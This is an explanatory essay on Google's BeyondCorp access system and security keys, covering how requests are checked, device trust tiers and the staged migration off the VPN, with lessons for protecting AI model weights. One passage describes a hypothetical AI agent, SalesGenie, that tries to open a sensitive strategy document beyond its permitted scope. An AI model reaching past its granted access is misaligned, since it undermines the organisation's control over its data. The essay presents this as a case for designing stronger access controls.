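# Google's BeyondCorp and Security Keys: Strong Access Controls That Staff Kept, and What They Suggest for AI Model Weights

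## What did Google replace, and why?

BeyondCorp is the system Google's employees use to reach internal services such as the company's bug tracker, code-review tool and finance software. It checks the user and device behind each request, and gives no extra access to requests from the office network. A security key is a small hardware device that holds private keys and signs a login challenge when its owner touches it. Google has required all its employees to use one since early 2017. These two controls replaced an arrangement, common at most large companies, in which a password, a short code and a connection to the office network gave a person very broad access.

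Both controls are strict, and both applied to tens of thousands of people, many of whom had the skill to get around them. They are worth studying because they lasted. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Google's own engineers, and some of the claims below have no other source. Google also sells zero-trust products, so it has a commercial interest in how these controls are seen.

### Perimeter security and the VPN

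Perimeter security means guarding the edge of a company's network and trusting whatever is inside. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the first published paper on the project, compares this to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate can go anywhere inside. A company's walls are its firewalls, which filter traffic between its network and the internet. Google had what it called a privileged network inside its firewalls, from which an employee's computer could reach servers directly.

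Staff who were travelling or working at home used a VPN (virtual private network). Software on the laptop opens an encrypted connection to a company gateway, and the laptop then works much as if it were plugged into the office network. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) describes this combination of firewall and VPN as the way most organisations protect themselves.

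A firewall at the edge of a network does not stop attacks that begin behind it. Suppose an employee's laptop picks up a malicious program in a hotel. When the employee brings the laptop into the office the next morning, or connects over the VPN, the program can reach the same internal systems as the laptop. It can try one server after another until it finds an unpatched flaw or a saved password, and then start again from there. If the VPN accepts a stolen password, a thief can do the same from their own computer, because the VPN connects it to the internal network.

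Security engineers call this spread from machine to machine "lateral movement". Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that once attackers breach the perimeter, further lateral movement is "unhindered". That is slightly overstated, since many internal servers require their own login, but an intruder on the network can still try to get into all of them. Rose and colleagues compare the trusted area inside the perimeter to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted equally and the checkpoint no longer controls what they do. They propose moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting, so that the trusted area behind it shrinks.

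By 2011, according to Tishbi and colleagues, Google's trusted area was growing. People worked from coffee shops and buses, and on phones and tablets, where a VPN is a nuisance. Some corporate services had moved to cloud providers outside the perimeter. Contractors worked inside it, in Google's offices, though they needed only a few internal resources. Staff also regularly brought in vulnerable or compromised laptops. Location had become a poor basis for granting access, because relying on it let in untrustworthy machines and hindered trustworthy employees.

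### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate infrastructure. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a statement by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, traced the attack to China and disclosed that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in businesses from finance to chemicals. Google believed that a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers apparently got into two accounts and saw account details and subject lines, but no message text. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

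How the intruders moved around inside Google is less certain, because the public account comes from one unnamed source who spoke to *The New York Times*. iTnews' *Insider reveals details of Google hacks* quotes the source as saying that an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message and reached a "poisoned" website. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*, the attackers went from the infected computer to those of software developers at Google's headquarters, and then to a software repository that gave them the source code of a program called Gaia. Gaia let users and employees sign in once for most of Google's services. CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System* reports that the raid on it took less than two days.

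If this account is right, the attack began when one person clicked a link, and every later step came from a computer that the network already trusted, so the attackers did not have to break through the network's outer defenses.

Secondary accounts directly attribute BeyondCorp to the intrusion. SiliconANGLE (2018) dates the project's creation to 2010, after the break-in, and an unsigned web page, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, says Aurora prompted it. Google's engineers are less direct. Ward and Beyer never mention Aurora, though they remark that Google's experience had proved faith in the internal network misplaced. Tishbi and colleagues don't mention it either, and their list of reasons starts with productivity.

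The intrusion and the project were almost certainly connected, since Drummond wrote in January 2010 that Google had already used what it learned to make architectural improvements. Most likely, the intrusion made the project urgent, and irritation with the VPN gave it a second purpose, which was to rid staff of a chore. That gave the project a better chance of keeping their goodwill than if it had only added checks.

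### Phishing and one-time passcodes

Checking every request helps little if an attacker can log in as somebody else. Attackers usually do this by phishing. They send a message that leads the victim to a copy of a familiar login page, where the victim types in a password. The standard defense is two-factor login, which requires something the user has, such as a phone, as well as something the user knows.

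Many companies use a one-time passcode as the second factor, a short code that the user reads off a phone and that works only once. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, reports that Google employees relied on codes from a phone app, Google Authenticator, before 2017. Such a code stops a thief who has bought a list of old passwords. It does much less against a live phishing page, because a user who will type a password into a fake page will usually type the code there too. The attacker's server forwards both to the real site within seconds, while the code is still valid. Codes sent by text message are also vulnerable because, as KrebsOnSecurity describes, a thief can persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to another phone. A security key gives the user nothing to read or type, and its signature is tied to the web address the browser is actually connected to.

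### Authentication, authorization and zero trust

Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorization determines what that person may do. In Ward and Beyer's example, Google can restrict its bug tracker to full-time engineers using an engineering device. It can also set looser requirements for an engineer who wants to read an entry than for one who wants to change it. Perimeter security based much of both decisions on whether someone was on the network. Security keys strengthen only authentication, so they do not reduce the access of an employee who has far too much. BeyondCorp authenticates the person and the device, then applies a rule about what the two together may reach.

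This approach is generally called zero trust. John Kindervag coined the term while at the research firm Forrester, but the idea is older. Rose and colleagues trace it to a US defence programme called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which by 2004 was arguing against trust based on network location. Their definition, in NIST's Special Publication 800-207, has become the usual reference, and NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, builds on it. They define zero trust as a collection of concepts "designed to minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that defenders assume is already compromised.

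In this definition, "least privilege" means giving a person or program only the permissions that the task needs. "Per-request" means that the system decides on each request separately, even after a successful login. The definition says "minimize uncertainty" because no check can prove that a request is legitimate, and checks can only raise the system owner's confidence. The assumption about the network means treating the office network as no more trustworthy than an airport's Wi-Fi.

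Google's own version is in one respect stricter than NIST's list of principles. Tishbi and colleagues require authentication, authorization and encryption for every request and "not just the initial access", whereas Rose and colleagues speak of granting access per session, and allow that the check on the requester may have happened only "sometime recently". They also expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security. Google did too, for a long time, as the dates show:

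- 2010 or 2011: work on BeyondCorp begins. SiliconANGLE gives the earlier year; Google itself dates the mission, to let every employee work from untrusted networks without a VPN, from 2011.
- 2013: the engineers Jan Monsch and Harald Wagener present the project at LISA, a conference for system administrators. iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network* quotes Wagener's view that "firewalls don't help".
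- December 2014: Ward and Beyer publish the first paper, with the migration well under way but unfinished.
- Early 2017: Google begins to require security keys. By mid-2018 it has more than 85,000 employees.
- June 2023: Gonçalves (2023), in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust*, gives an account of the last difficult cases, the tools and teams that did not fit the new system.
- July 2026: Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, announce an extension that authorizes each single action by a person or an AI agent.

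The last entry reflects a change in who or what asks for access. BeyondCorp assumed human users working at human speed and treated the application as the unit of trust. Valente and Zalewski (2026), two members of the security staff at Google's parent company, Alphabet, write in *Beyond Zero* that these assumptions no longer suffice.

### Model weights and the people near them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explains that theft is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also escapes the owner's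 monitoring and usage limits, which is why RAND treats theft as a possible matter of national security as well as of commerce. Leaks are permanent, and by 2024 RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, involving a model that was among the most capable of its time.

Some companies clearly want other companies' models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so these firms did not take any weights. They went to great trouble to imitate models that they could have copied exactly with the weights.

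In some ways weights are easier to guard than most secrets. They take up terabytes, so a copy in transit is hard to hide, and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full set. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, which it cannot do with the know-how in its researchers' heads. Still, some people and programs need privileged weight access, meaning permission to read, copy or move the weights or to administer the systems that hold them. Much like Google's developers in 2009, they need access to something valuable to do their ordinary work.

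Controls can lead engineers to create workarounds, which are unapproved routes that avoid the controls. If the approved way to move a file takes an hour and a homemade script takes a minute, an engineer with a deadline has a reason to write the script, and usually the skill and system rights to do so. The security team may not know that a workaround exists, whereas an exception is an official release from a control, so somebody can count it. Tishbi and colleagues warn that a difficult migration frustrates employees, and they advise others to be ready to grant and manage exceptions in the early stages.

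Google had some early encouragement on this point when it removed the Flash media player from its Macs and let staff opt out. iTnews quotes the security engineer Greg Castle as saying the software came off 94 percent of machines "with barely a whimper". But few people needed Flash for their work. Year after year, engineers had to go through BeyondCorp to reach nearly every internal tool they used, and use a security key to get into their accounts. Did staff keep these two controls because they were easy, because they were unavoidable, or for some other reason?

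## How does BeyondCorp decide whether to allow a request?

Suppose a Google engineer opens a laptop at an airport and clicks a bookmark for the company's internal code-review tool. The page loads like any other website, but first several systems check the laptop, the engineer and the rules for that tool. They repeat these checks at the next click. Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017) write in *BeyondCorp 5* that the vast majority of Google's users never see any of this. They helped build the system, so they are not neutral, but its design does keep most of the work away from the user.

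### One request, step by step

The code-review tool is Ward and Beyer's own example. Its name appears in the public directory of internet addresses, so a browser anywhere can look it up. The address leads to the access proxy, the gateway through which requests to internal services pass, and the tool sits behind it. A request then goes as follows:

1. The laptop presents its device certificate, a cryptographic credential that identifies one company-managed computer. The matching private key stays on the laptop, ideally in a security chip, and the laptop proves that it holds the key without sending it.
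2. If the proxy does not recognise the user, it redirects the browser to Google's single sign-on system. The engineer enters a password and uses a second factor (a security key, since 2017). The sign-on system issues a short-lived token and returns the browser to the proxy.
3. The proxy now has an identity for the device and one for the person. It refers the request to the Access Control Engine, which applies the company's access rules.
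4. The engine confirms that the person belongs to the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that the laptop's own trust level is sufficient.
5. If every check succeeds, the proxy forwards the request to the tool. If any check fails, the proxy refuses it.
6. The proxy logs the user, the device, the response and enough detail to reconstruct the decision later.

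Most clicks skip the login because the browser still holds a valid token, but every click goes through step 4. If the engineer moves to the sales department or the laptop fails a security scan, access can therefore change before the next login. According to Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, Google requires all traffic from staff computers to servers to be authenticated, authorized, encrypted and independently logged.

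*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes further precautions between the proxy and the tool. The proxy removes the user's login credential before it forwards a request, so a compromised tool cannot send the credential back through the proxy and pose as the user. The proxy and the tool also authenticate each other over an encrypted link, so the tool can rely on any information the proxy attaches to the request. For example, the proxy can attach the laptop's trust level, and the tool can then show less detail to a less trusted device.

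In a Google building, the laptop first presents its certificate to the network equipment, which assigns the laptop to the non-privileged network. There it can reach the internet, a few basic services such as the one that sets its clock, and the systems that manage its software. It still has to go through the access proxy to reach the code-review tool, as it did at the airport. The network equipment assigns a computer without a valid certificate to a guest or repair network.

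Location can still count against a request. Ward and Beyer note that logging in from a new place may change a user's trust level, and *Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) mentions restrictions on internet addresses with a known malicious history.

BeyondCorp refused about 12 million requests a day for web traffic alone, according to Escobedo and colleagues. Google had just over 61,000 employees at the time (Janosko and La Prairie, 2017, *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces*), so that would be nearly 200 refusals per employee per day. Most of them almost certainly came from automated requests, or from outsiders, since anyone on the internet can reach the proxy. Employees who are turned away can open a page that explains why.

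### Trust tiers

A trust tier is a level that Google assigns to a device from its current state. Every resource, whether an application, a database or a laboratory network, has a minimum tier. Combined with the checks on the user, the rule is:

*A request succeeds only if the device's tier is equal to or higher than the resource's minimum tier, and the user meets the resource's conditions on identity and group membership.*

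A request must meet both conditions, however easily it meets one of them. A vice-president with an unpatched laptop fails the first, and a salesperson whose laptop meets every requirement still fails the second if the tool is only for engineers. A "resource" can also be smaller than a whole service. For example, the bug tracker has separate requirements for reading entries and changing them.

Google started with four tiers. Security engineers liked the precision, but according to Tishbi and colleagues, employees could not work out which tier they needed for all their tools, and the extra middle tier caused "intense confusion without much benefit". Most devices now fall into one of three tiers: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. Within limits, employees can choose their tier, so someone who wants more control over a laptop can accept access to less company data.

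The example below applies the rule to one engineer, one laptop and three resources. Osborn and colleagues sketch the laptop's four states, but the resources and their minimum tiers are illustrative. The code-review tool requires at least Highly-Privileged Access, and the staff handbook requires at least Basic Access. The repair service, which supplies updates, is open to any device that Google owns and expects to be in use.

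| State of the laptop | Tier | Code review | Handbook | Repair service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully patched | Highly-Privileged Access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minor patch overdue | Basic Access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critical patch missing | Untrusted, but known to Google | No | No | Yes |
| Reported stolen | None | No | No | No |

The engineer's job, password and security key are the same in every row. Only the laptop has changed.

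When a non-critical patch comes out, users get a grace period before their access drops to the level in the second row, according to *Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018). Osborn and colleagues suggest giving a device a few business days to update if it is to keep a high tier. The third row covers untrusted laptops, which need updates to become trustworthy even though the store of company software is itself a sensitive system. King and colleagues therefore use a state called "Identified" for a machine that is in the inventory but not currently trusted. It can fetch repair software and little else.

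The last row depends on someone noticing the theft. Google requires employees to report a lost or stolen device before they can get a replacement, which gives them a good reason to report it promptly. Until they do, the laptop keeps its tier, and the thief's main obstacle is the user's login.

### How Google works out a device's tier

Every tier depends on the Device Inventory Service, a continuously updated record of Google's computers and phones. Osborn and colleagues report that by 2016 it took in about three million changes a day from more than 15 sources, and had accumulated billions of changes totaling over 80 terabytes. Google keeps this history so that investigators can reconstruct a device's state at a given time.

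Software generates some of the data, such as the operating system version, the installed programs and the result of the last security scan. These observed data change constantly. IT staff maintain other data by hand, such as the device's assigned owner and the people who may use it, and these prescribed data rarely change. Google compares the sources to find contradictions and does not assume that any one of them is correct.

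Matching all these records to the right machine is hard because each system identifies the machine differently. The asset database may file a laptop under its asset tag and serial number, while the disk-encryption system uses the hard drive's serial number, the certificate system uses the certificate's fingerprint, and the network's tables use the network card's address. The service can merge the four records only after a program on the laptop reports several of these identifiers together. If a technician later replaces the hard drive or moves a motherboard from one laptop to another, the service has to work out again which records belong to which machine.

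The device certificate gives the service a more stable way to identify a device. If a laptop has a different certificate, the service treats it as a different device, even if everything else matches. If the same certificate is on two machines, the service detects that their other identifiers don't match and lowers their trust tiers.

A program called the Trust Inferer then sets the tier. It consults dozens of fields, and to qualify for a high tier a laptop might have to meet all of these requirements:

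- its disk is encrypted;
- all the company's management programs run successfully;
- it has the latest security patches;
- the data from all sources agree.

The Trust Inferer re-evaluates a device whenever the device's data change or it stops reporting. An intruder therefore cannot rely on switching off the reporting software to keep a laptop at its last good tier. The Trust Inferer can also apply an exception that overrides the usual result.

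Because this happens before anyone makes a request, the proxy has little to calculate when one comes in. Google can also lower the tier of devices that are switched off, and it once blocked phones that might have been exposed to Stagefright, a serious Android flaw, before they tried to connect. A new tier typically reaches the gateways in under a second, though changes from sources the service has to poll can take several minutes. The engine checks some facts at the time of the request, such as whether the user has just completed a two-factor login, because they can't be determined in advance.

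Google at first treated a valid certificate as proof that a device was trustworthy. Tishbi and colleagues explain that it stopped because a new security requirement could take a year to reach every laptop if certificates lasted a year, while staff would have to renew them constantly if they lasted a day. The only penalty for a laptop that fell short was also to revoke its certificate, which cut off all its access at once. Google now uses the certificate only to identify the device, and uses the inventory to determine its trust tier.

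When a certificate is stolen, Google therefore lowers the device's tier instead of publishing a list of revoked certificates for every gateway to consult, as companies normally do. Cittadini and colleagues argue that Google would keep control even if it lost the master key that signs certificates, because the gateways do not trust a new certificate until the inventory has catalogued it. In 2016, users still had to restart the browser when a new certificate arrived, and phones could not present one without bothering the user, so Google recognized phones by an identifier from the operating system instead.

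### Why more trusted devices get shorter logins

Google gives its most trusted devices the shortest logins. Osborn and colleagues explain that as a device gains access to more sensitive data, Google requires more frequent tests that the user is present, so credentials on that device expire sooner. A thief who takes over a session on a high-tier device can reach more data, so a shorter session limits the possible loss.

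So nobody should have a higher tier than their work requires. Osborn and colleagues give the example of a catering company whose delivery crew needs the address of a wedding but not access to the billing system. With a low tier, the crew can get the address with fewer login prompts and less pressure to install updates immediately, and the company spends less on maintaining their devices.

Google seems to have followed this advice only in part. In the last part of *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, Gonçalves and O'Malley (2019) write that internal services required the highest tier by default, and that teams that wanted to allow a riskier tier had to work out a solution with security engineers. With only three tiers, system owners also had to choose the stricter one when in doubt. Two years earlier, SecurityWeek had reported that Google hoped service owners would assign the right tiers themselves.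 A strict default protects services whose owners don't think about tiers, but it also pushes ordinary users towards a high tier, which brings extra prompts. Google accepted more interruptions to keep the system understandable.

Valente and Zalewski suggest another way to cut interruptions. A future system might skip the security-key touch when someone signs in at their usual time and place, and require it again when their behavior changes. However, an attacker who could imitate that routine would also avoid the touch.

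### Rules at the proxy and rules in each service

The Access Control Engine checks each request against a list of rules and applies only the first that matches, as firewalls traditionally do. Company-wide rules are broad, such as one that bars low-tier devices from submitting source code. Rules for a particular service usually concern people, such as one that lets vendors in a certain group use a certain application.

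The order of the rules therefore matters. Suppose an early rule refuses everyone on a list of revoked users, and a later rule admits all engineers to the code-review tool. The early rule would refuse an engineer who left the company this morning. If the two rules were reversed, the former employee would get in. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier rule can keep a later one from taking effect, but found that their security team could reason about the list of rules fairly easily.

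The paper also describes using the list in an emergency, when attackers could exploit a newly discovered flaw in third-party plugins that came with Google's Chrome browser. The security team added a high-priority rule that sent anyone with an out-of-date Chrome to a page of update instructions, and enforced it across the whole company within 30 minutes. People can easily ignore an email asking them to update, but this rule kept them from their work until they did. The number of vulnerable browsers "dropped very quickly", although the paper gives no figures.

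The proxy can decide whether an engineer may open the bug tracker, for example, but whether that engineer may edit a particular entry depends on details that only the bug tracker holds. Google therefore leaves finer rules to each service. Developers do not have to build their own login and device checks, but they still decide who may do what inside their application. If they write no finer rules, everyone the proxy admits can use everything in the application.

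Valente and Zalewski illustrate the weakness with an imaginary AI agent, SalesGenie, that has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document. The agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid identities and an authorized machine, so the BeyondCorp check allows the request. Under their proposed successor, Beyond Zero, the system would also consider what the document contains and whether the employee's work relates to it. The example is somewhat unfair as a criticism of BeyondCorp, since a strict rule on the document would also have stopped the agent, though somebody would have had to write that rule in advance.

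Adkins and Ramamoorthy describe early internal prototypes and deployments of Beyond Zero. InfoQ's *Google Publishes Successor to BeyondCorp* (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational". Other readers object that an access control should be consistent, while an AI system's judgement may vary from one occasion to the next. BeyondCorp's fixed rules are cruder, but engineers can test them before release and explain any refusal afterwards. Google's answer is to keep fixed rules as a minimum and add AI judgement on top.

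### Traffic that does not come from a browser

An access proxy suits web traffic, and most of Google's internal tools were already websites. Engineers also use SSH, a protocol for controlling another computer by typed commands. SSH can identify the user but has no built-in way to identify the device. Google therefore wrapped SSH traffic inside a web connection. The outer connection identifies the device and the inner one identifies the user, so nobody has to rewrite SSH. Cittadini and colleagues describe the slowdown for similar wrapped traffic as negligible.

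Some command-line programs can make web requests but cannot present a certificate, so Google runs a local proxy on the user's computer that supplies it. For applications from outside vendors that expect a direct connection to their server, Google built encrypted tunnels. The access proxy checks the user and the device when a tunnel opens, and the tunnel, unlike the old VPN, reaches only the services that the application needs. Remote desktop software cannot tolerate the delay of sending every packet through the access proxy, so the access proxy authorizes each session once, at the start.

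This last arrangement is a compromise, because one check at the start of a session is weaker than a check on every request. BeyondCorp mainly governs how employees and their devices reach internal services. Gonçalves and O'Malley note that traffic between servers inside Google's production data centers does not necessarily rely on it, although many systems there use it. A program already running on a production server may be subject to other controls.

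### Healthy devices and the new perimeter

This design moves trust from the network to the laptop, so the laptop must be secure. King and colleagues call a device healthy if it can withstand most attacks and, when an attack succeeds, provides enough information to contain the damage. They include the second condition because they expect some attacks to succeed. An employee's laptop holds company credentials but is also used for personal email, social media and software from strangers, and attackers target its user more than anything else.

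King and colleagues list ten kinds of threat and pair each with a control. An inventory keeps out unknown devices. A list of approved software stops most malicious programs from running. King and colleagues prefer this to a list of forbidden software because people need a finite set of programs for their work, while there is no limit to the number of bad ones. Sending the laptop's logs to a central system as events occur makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence. Cryptographic checks of the machine, from its lowest-level software up to the operating system, can reveal tampering that would otherwise stay hidden on a compromised laptop.

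They conclude that "the platforms that make up the fleet are the new perimeter." Specialists ran the old firewalls, but the perimeter now includes every managed device. Tishbi and colleagues count several hundred thousand of these devices, used by people all over the world. An attacker who takes over one healthy laptop may be able to use whatever its owner can reach. But the attacker can no longer go directly from that laptop to any server on the network, because each attempt has to go through the proxy, which checks and records it.

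A high tier means that a laptop meets a set of requirements, most of which concern its configuration. A fully patched laptop can still be compromised through a previously unknown flaw, so Google's detection team can remove trust from any machine that behaves maliciously, whatever its settings. The requirements vary between operating systems. King and colleagues point out that Chrome OS tightly controls which software runs, while Linux comes with nothing comparable, and they admit that comparing platforms still depends on human judgement.

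The system makes temporary devices convenient to use. An employee who has forgotten a laptop can borrow one from a self-service station for up to five days. When the employee returns it or the five days run out, the system revokes the laptop's certificate and lowers its trust level.

### When the data are wrong or the proxy fails

If a company grants access based on its device inventory, a clerical error can lock out honest staff. Osborn and colleagues describe typing mistakes, missing entries and repairs that left one record with data from two laptops. To fix such a record, someone may have to pick up the machines and read their labels. Tishbi and colleagues add that even serial numbers are not always unique, particularly on virtual desktops, where users may choose the number themselves. Mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices can lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their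 tools.

Google dealt with many inventory errors before they could do harm. It audited the whole fleet before introducing BeyondCorp, replaced typing with barcode scanners where it could, and now refuses to install an operating system on a new computer until its inventory record is correct. Engineers also keep artificial device records in the live system and check that each still receives the expected tier. If a laptop loses its tier by mistake, its user may be able to diagnose the problem from a phone that is still trusted.

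A faulty rule can do more harm than a faulty record because it can affect every device at once. Tishbi and colleagues call the ability to remove trust quickly a "double edged sword". Before enforcing a rule, Google measures how many devices would lose trust under it, using dashboards that cover 30 days. It tries changes on a small part of the fleet first, and recommends alarms for sudden rises or falls in the number of trusted machines. In an emergency, it can extend a grace period to everyone. The rule against old browsers took effect in half an hour, and a mistaken rule could spread just as fast, so engineers also need a quick way to reverse one.

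The access proxy raises a similar worry. If every internal website depends on it, a failure could stop work across the company and block the engineers who need those websites to repair the proxy. Google runs the proxy with the same reliability methods as its public services and keeps local copies of the data it needs, so it can keep making decisions if the inventory goes down. Cittadini and colleagues call the proxy very stable but give no record of outages.

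Google built ways to repair the system in the worst case without relying on the proxy. Osborn and colleagues write that an "extremely small subset of privileged maintainers" can replay the log of inventory changes to restore an earlier state, and can change the access rules to start a recovery. Gonçalves and O'Malley accept that some privileged network access will probably always be necessary, both to maintain the network and to get in during an outage. So even in a system designed to trust no network, a few people need a way around the normal gateway, which Google has to protect by other means.

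## How did Google move its staff off the VPN without stopping their work?

When Google began building BeyondCorp, its staff depended on the privileged network for nearly all their work. Many internal programs needed a direct connection to a server and would fail on any computer that lost it. Google had about 42,000 employees in 2013, according to iTnews, and it wanted to change how all of them connected without interrupting their work. In Software Engineering Daily's 2018 interview *Google BeyondCorp*, Max Saltonstall, a technical director at Google and co-author of several BeyondCorp papers, says the migration took about as much work as the design.

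### A second network with the final rules

Peck and colleagues considered tightening the old network by blocking direct access to one server after another. They decided against it because the blocks would have been hard to coordinate across the network and risky for the applications. Each block would also have affected all of that server's remaining users at once.

Google set up the non-privileged network with its final rules before putting any computers on it, then moved computers across gradually. If somebody's work broke after the move, Google could return their laptop to the old network while everyone else carried on.

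Google installed a device certificate on every machine and set up a central server to assign each one individually to a network. At first the server only reproduced the existing assignments, including some complicated lists of special cases. Engineers ran it in an audit mode, compared its assignments with the old ones, and let it take over only when few differences remained. They could then move a laptop to another network by changing data on the server. Peck and colleagues report that this layer alone took years to deploy fully, and that several more years passed before the device inventory could supply its data.

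Google was just as cautious with its access rules. According to Osborn and colleagues, the first version copied the old perimeter model and applied only to untrusted devices, so nothing changed for people on the privileged network.

### Moving the applications first

A computer could move to the new network only when the tools its user needed worked from there. Each application's owners had to put it behind the access proxy, using tools and documentation from the BeyondCorp team. Ward and Beyer describe three stages. In the first, staff reached the application directly from the office, or over the VPN from elsewhere. In the second, people outside the privileged network could connect through the proxy, while people inside it still connected directly. In the third, everyone went through the proxy, including people still on the privileged network.

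The middle stage let Google test the new route while the old one still worked. Staff also benefited before they lost anything, because people at home or travelling could now open internal websites without starting the VPN. Peck and colleagues say that this dramatically reduced the work of using and supporting the VPN. By their "rough estimates", the gain in productivity easily outweighed the cost of building BeyondCorp, but they do not publish the estimates.

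Google used records of network traffic to decide which applications to move next. In an example from Saltonstall (2017), *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security*, a financial tool that a thousand people need comes before a travel-planning tool that only a dozen use. From the records, Google also found services that it believed it had shut down years before. Saltonstall counts this among the security benefits of the migration, which is reasonable because people are unlikely to patch a server they think has been shut down.

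### The simulator

The traffic records came from samples taken at the company's network switches. Engineers compared them with the new network's rules to produce a ranked list of the traffic those rules would have blocked. But a sample can easily miss something that one person does twice a month, so Google also installed a simulator on each computer to check all the computer's traffic against the same rules.

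The simulator had two modes. In logging mode, it let all traffic through and reported what the new network would have blocked. The source address in each report identified the person who would have had a problem, and the destination identified the service that needed work. In enforcement mode, it blocked that traffic, so the computer behaved as if it had already moved to the new network. Peck and colleagues explain that engineers could switch enforcement on and off much faster on a laptop than in the network. The engineers enforced the permanent rules in the network equipment, where neither a user nor an intruder on the laptop could tamper with them.

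Ward and Beyer's plan of 2014 used the simulator as follows:

1. Google chose a group of candidates by job, location or the tools they used.
2. It ran the simulator in logging mode and looked for computers on which the new rules would have allowed more than 99.9 percent of traffic over 30 consecutive days.
3. Where the figure was above 99.99 percent, it turned on enforcement. Users could switch back to logging mode if they needed to.
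4. After 30 successful days of enforcement, it recorded the result in the device inventory, which marked the computer as ready to join the non-privileged network the next time it connected.

Suppose a laptop makes 100,000 connections in a month. It would become a candidate if the new rules blocked fewer than 100 of them, and would qualify for enforcement if they blocked fewer than 10. These limits are strict, but they don't account for how important each connection is. An accountant might be unable to work without a payment system that they connect to only five times a month. The trial in enforcement mode would expose such a problem while the accountant could still undo the change.

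In 2018, Saltonstall described a shorter routine. Software replayed a computer's last 30 days of traffic against the new rules, and if everything would have worked, it emailed the owner and scheduled the move for seven days later. This was automatic, which mattered because Google had hundreds of thousands of machines to move. Google also moved whole groups together. For example, a finance team could move together if everyone on it used the same three tools and all three worked.

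A month of traffic can miss a tool that an employee uses only once a year. Saltonstall gives the example of an employee who is moved off the VPN in June and finds in December that a year-end accounting tool doesn't work through the proxy. Neither the employee nor the support desk is likely to connect the failure with a change made six months earlier. Google's engineers had not foreseen how much support staff would need a tool for tracing such failures, and they had to build one.

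### Reversing the default

The automatic process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year of Google switching it on, according to Peck and colleagues. Google had already put its browser-based applications behind the proxy before that year began, so the figure leaves out the years of preparation.

This method could not complete the migration because new cases kept arriving while engineers cleared the old ones. Google had no traffic history for new computers, so it put each one on the privileged network. People who had not yet moved could also start using new tools that depended on direct access.

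Once Google had fixed the most common problems, it reversed the rule. Until then, a computer that Google knew nothing about had kept its broad access. Now Google went site by site, assigning every computer to the non-privileged network and granting exceptions to people whose jobs depended on tools that still did not work there. Peck and colleagues describe this as a move from "Prove the user will be successful" to "Assume the user will be successful".

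The order probably mattered a great deal, because by the time Google made the strict setting the default, the simulator had already identified most of the people likely to have trouble. If Google had started with the strict default, it would have broken thousands of people's tools at once and learned of the problems from calls to the support desk.

Osborn and colleagues say that Google deliberately put pressure on the owners of incompatible services rather than on users. An engineer whose tool did not work on the new network could temporarily stay on the old one, while the tool's owner was accountable for an exception with an expiry date. Some of these exceptions lasted far longer than anyone intended.

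### Support and publicity

Google first ran a small pilot near the project team's offices, so that the people who had built the system could see what went wrong. It then expanded to places with local technical experts, and later to riskier work and more distant sites. It moved critical business processes only after it had a record of success. Peck and colleagues report that the technical support load fell even as the number of people and tools involved grew.

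A select group of support technicians learned the system before their colleagues and had more access to the tools for fixing problems. They got people working again, passed difficult cases to the engineers, and taught the rest of the support staff through talks, lunches and office hours. Tishbi and colleagues add that the project team included advocates for employees and for the help desk, who could object to a design that would burden either group.

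Google emailed each person selected for migration a timeline, an explanation of what would change and help links. Anyone with an urgent deadline could postpone the move through a web portal, without having to persuade a technician. Google also publicized the migration with laptop stickers, a logo and articles posted around the offices.

Google found that it could tell staff too much or too little about the changes. Osborn and colleagues write that staff who disliked change tended to overestimate its effects and ask for exemptions they did not need, while others got so many messages that they learned to ignore the important ones. With too few messages, people were surprised by changes and went to the support desk. The paper does not explain how to find the right amount.

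### What staff saw

New employees set up their laptops at first login. Google has already added the laptop to its inventory and assigned it an owner. When the employee signs in, the laptop requests its certificate, and then, according to Escobedo and colleagues, Google installs a Chrome extension. A green icon means that the connection is good and nearly all internal tools should work. Saltonstall (2017), in *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive*, says that after the first day, employees interact with BeyondCorp mostly through this extension.

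The extension downloads a file of rules for which requests the browser should send through the access proxy. The file updates automatically, so a team can launch a new internal website without anyone reconfiguring a laptop.

Hotels and airports often show a login page before they let a computer onto the internet, and this page prevents the extension from downloading its rules. To detect this, the extension tries to fetch a particular empty web page whenever the network changes. If anything else comes back, it treats the response as a login page and shows the user instructions to turn the proxy setting off briefly, log in to the Wi-Fi, and carry on.

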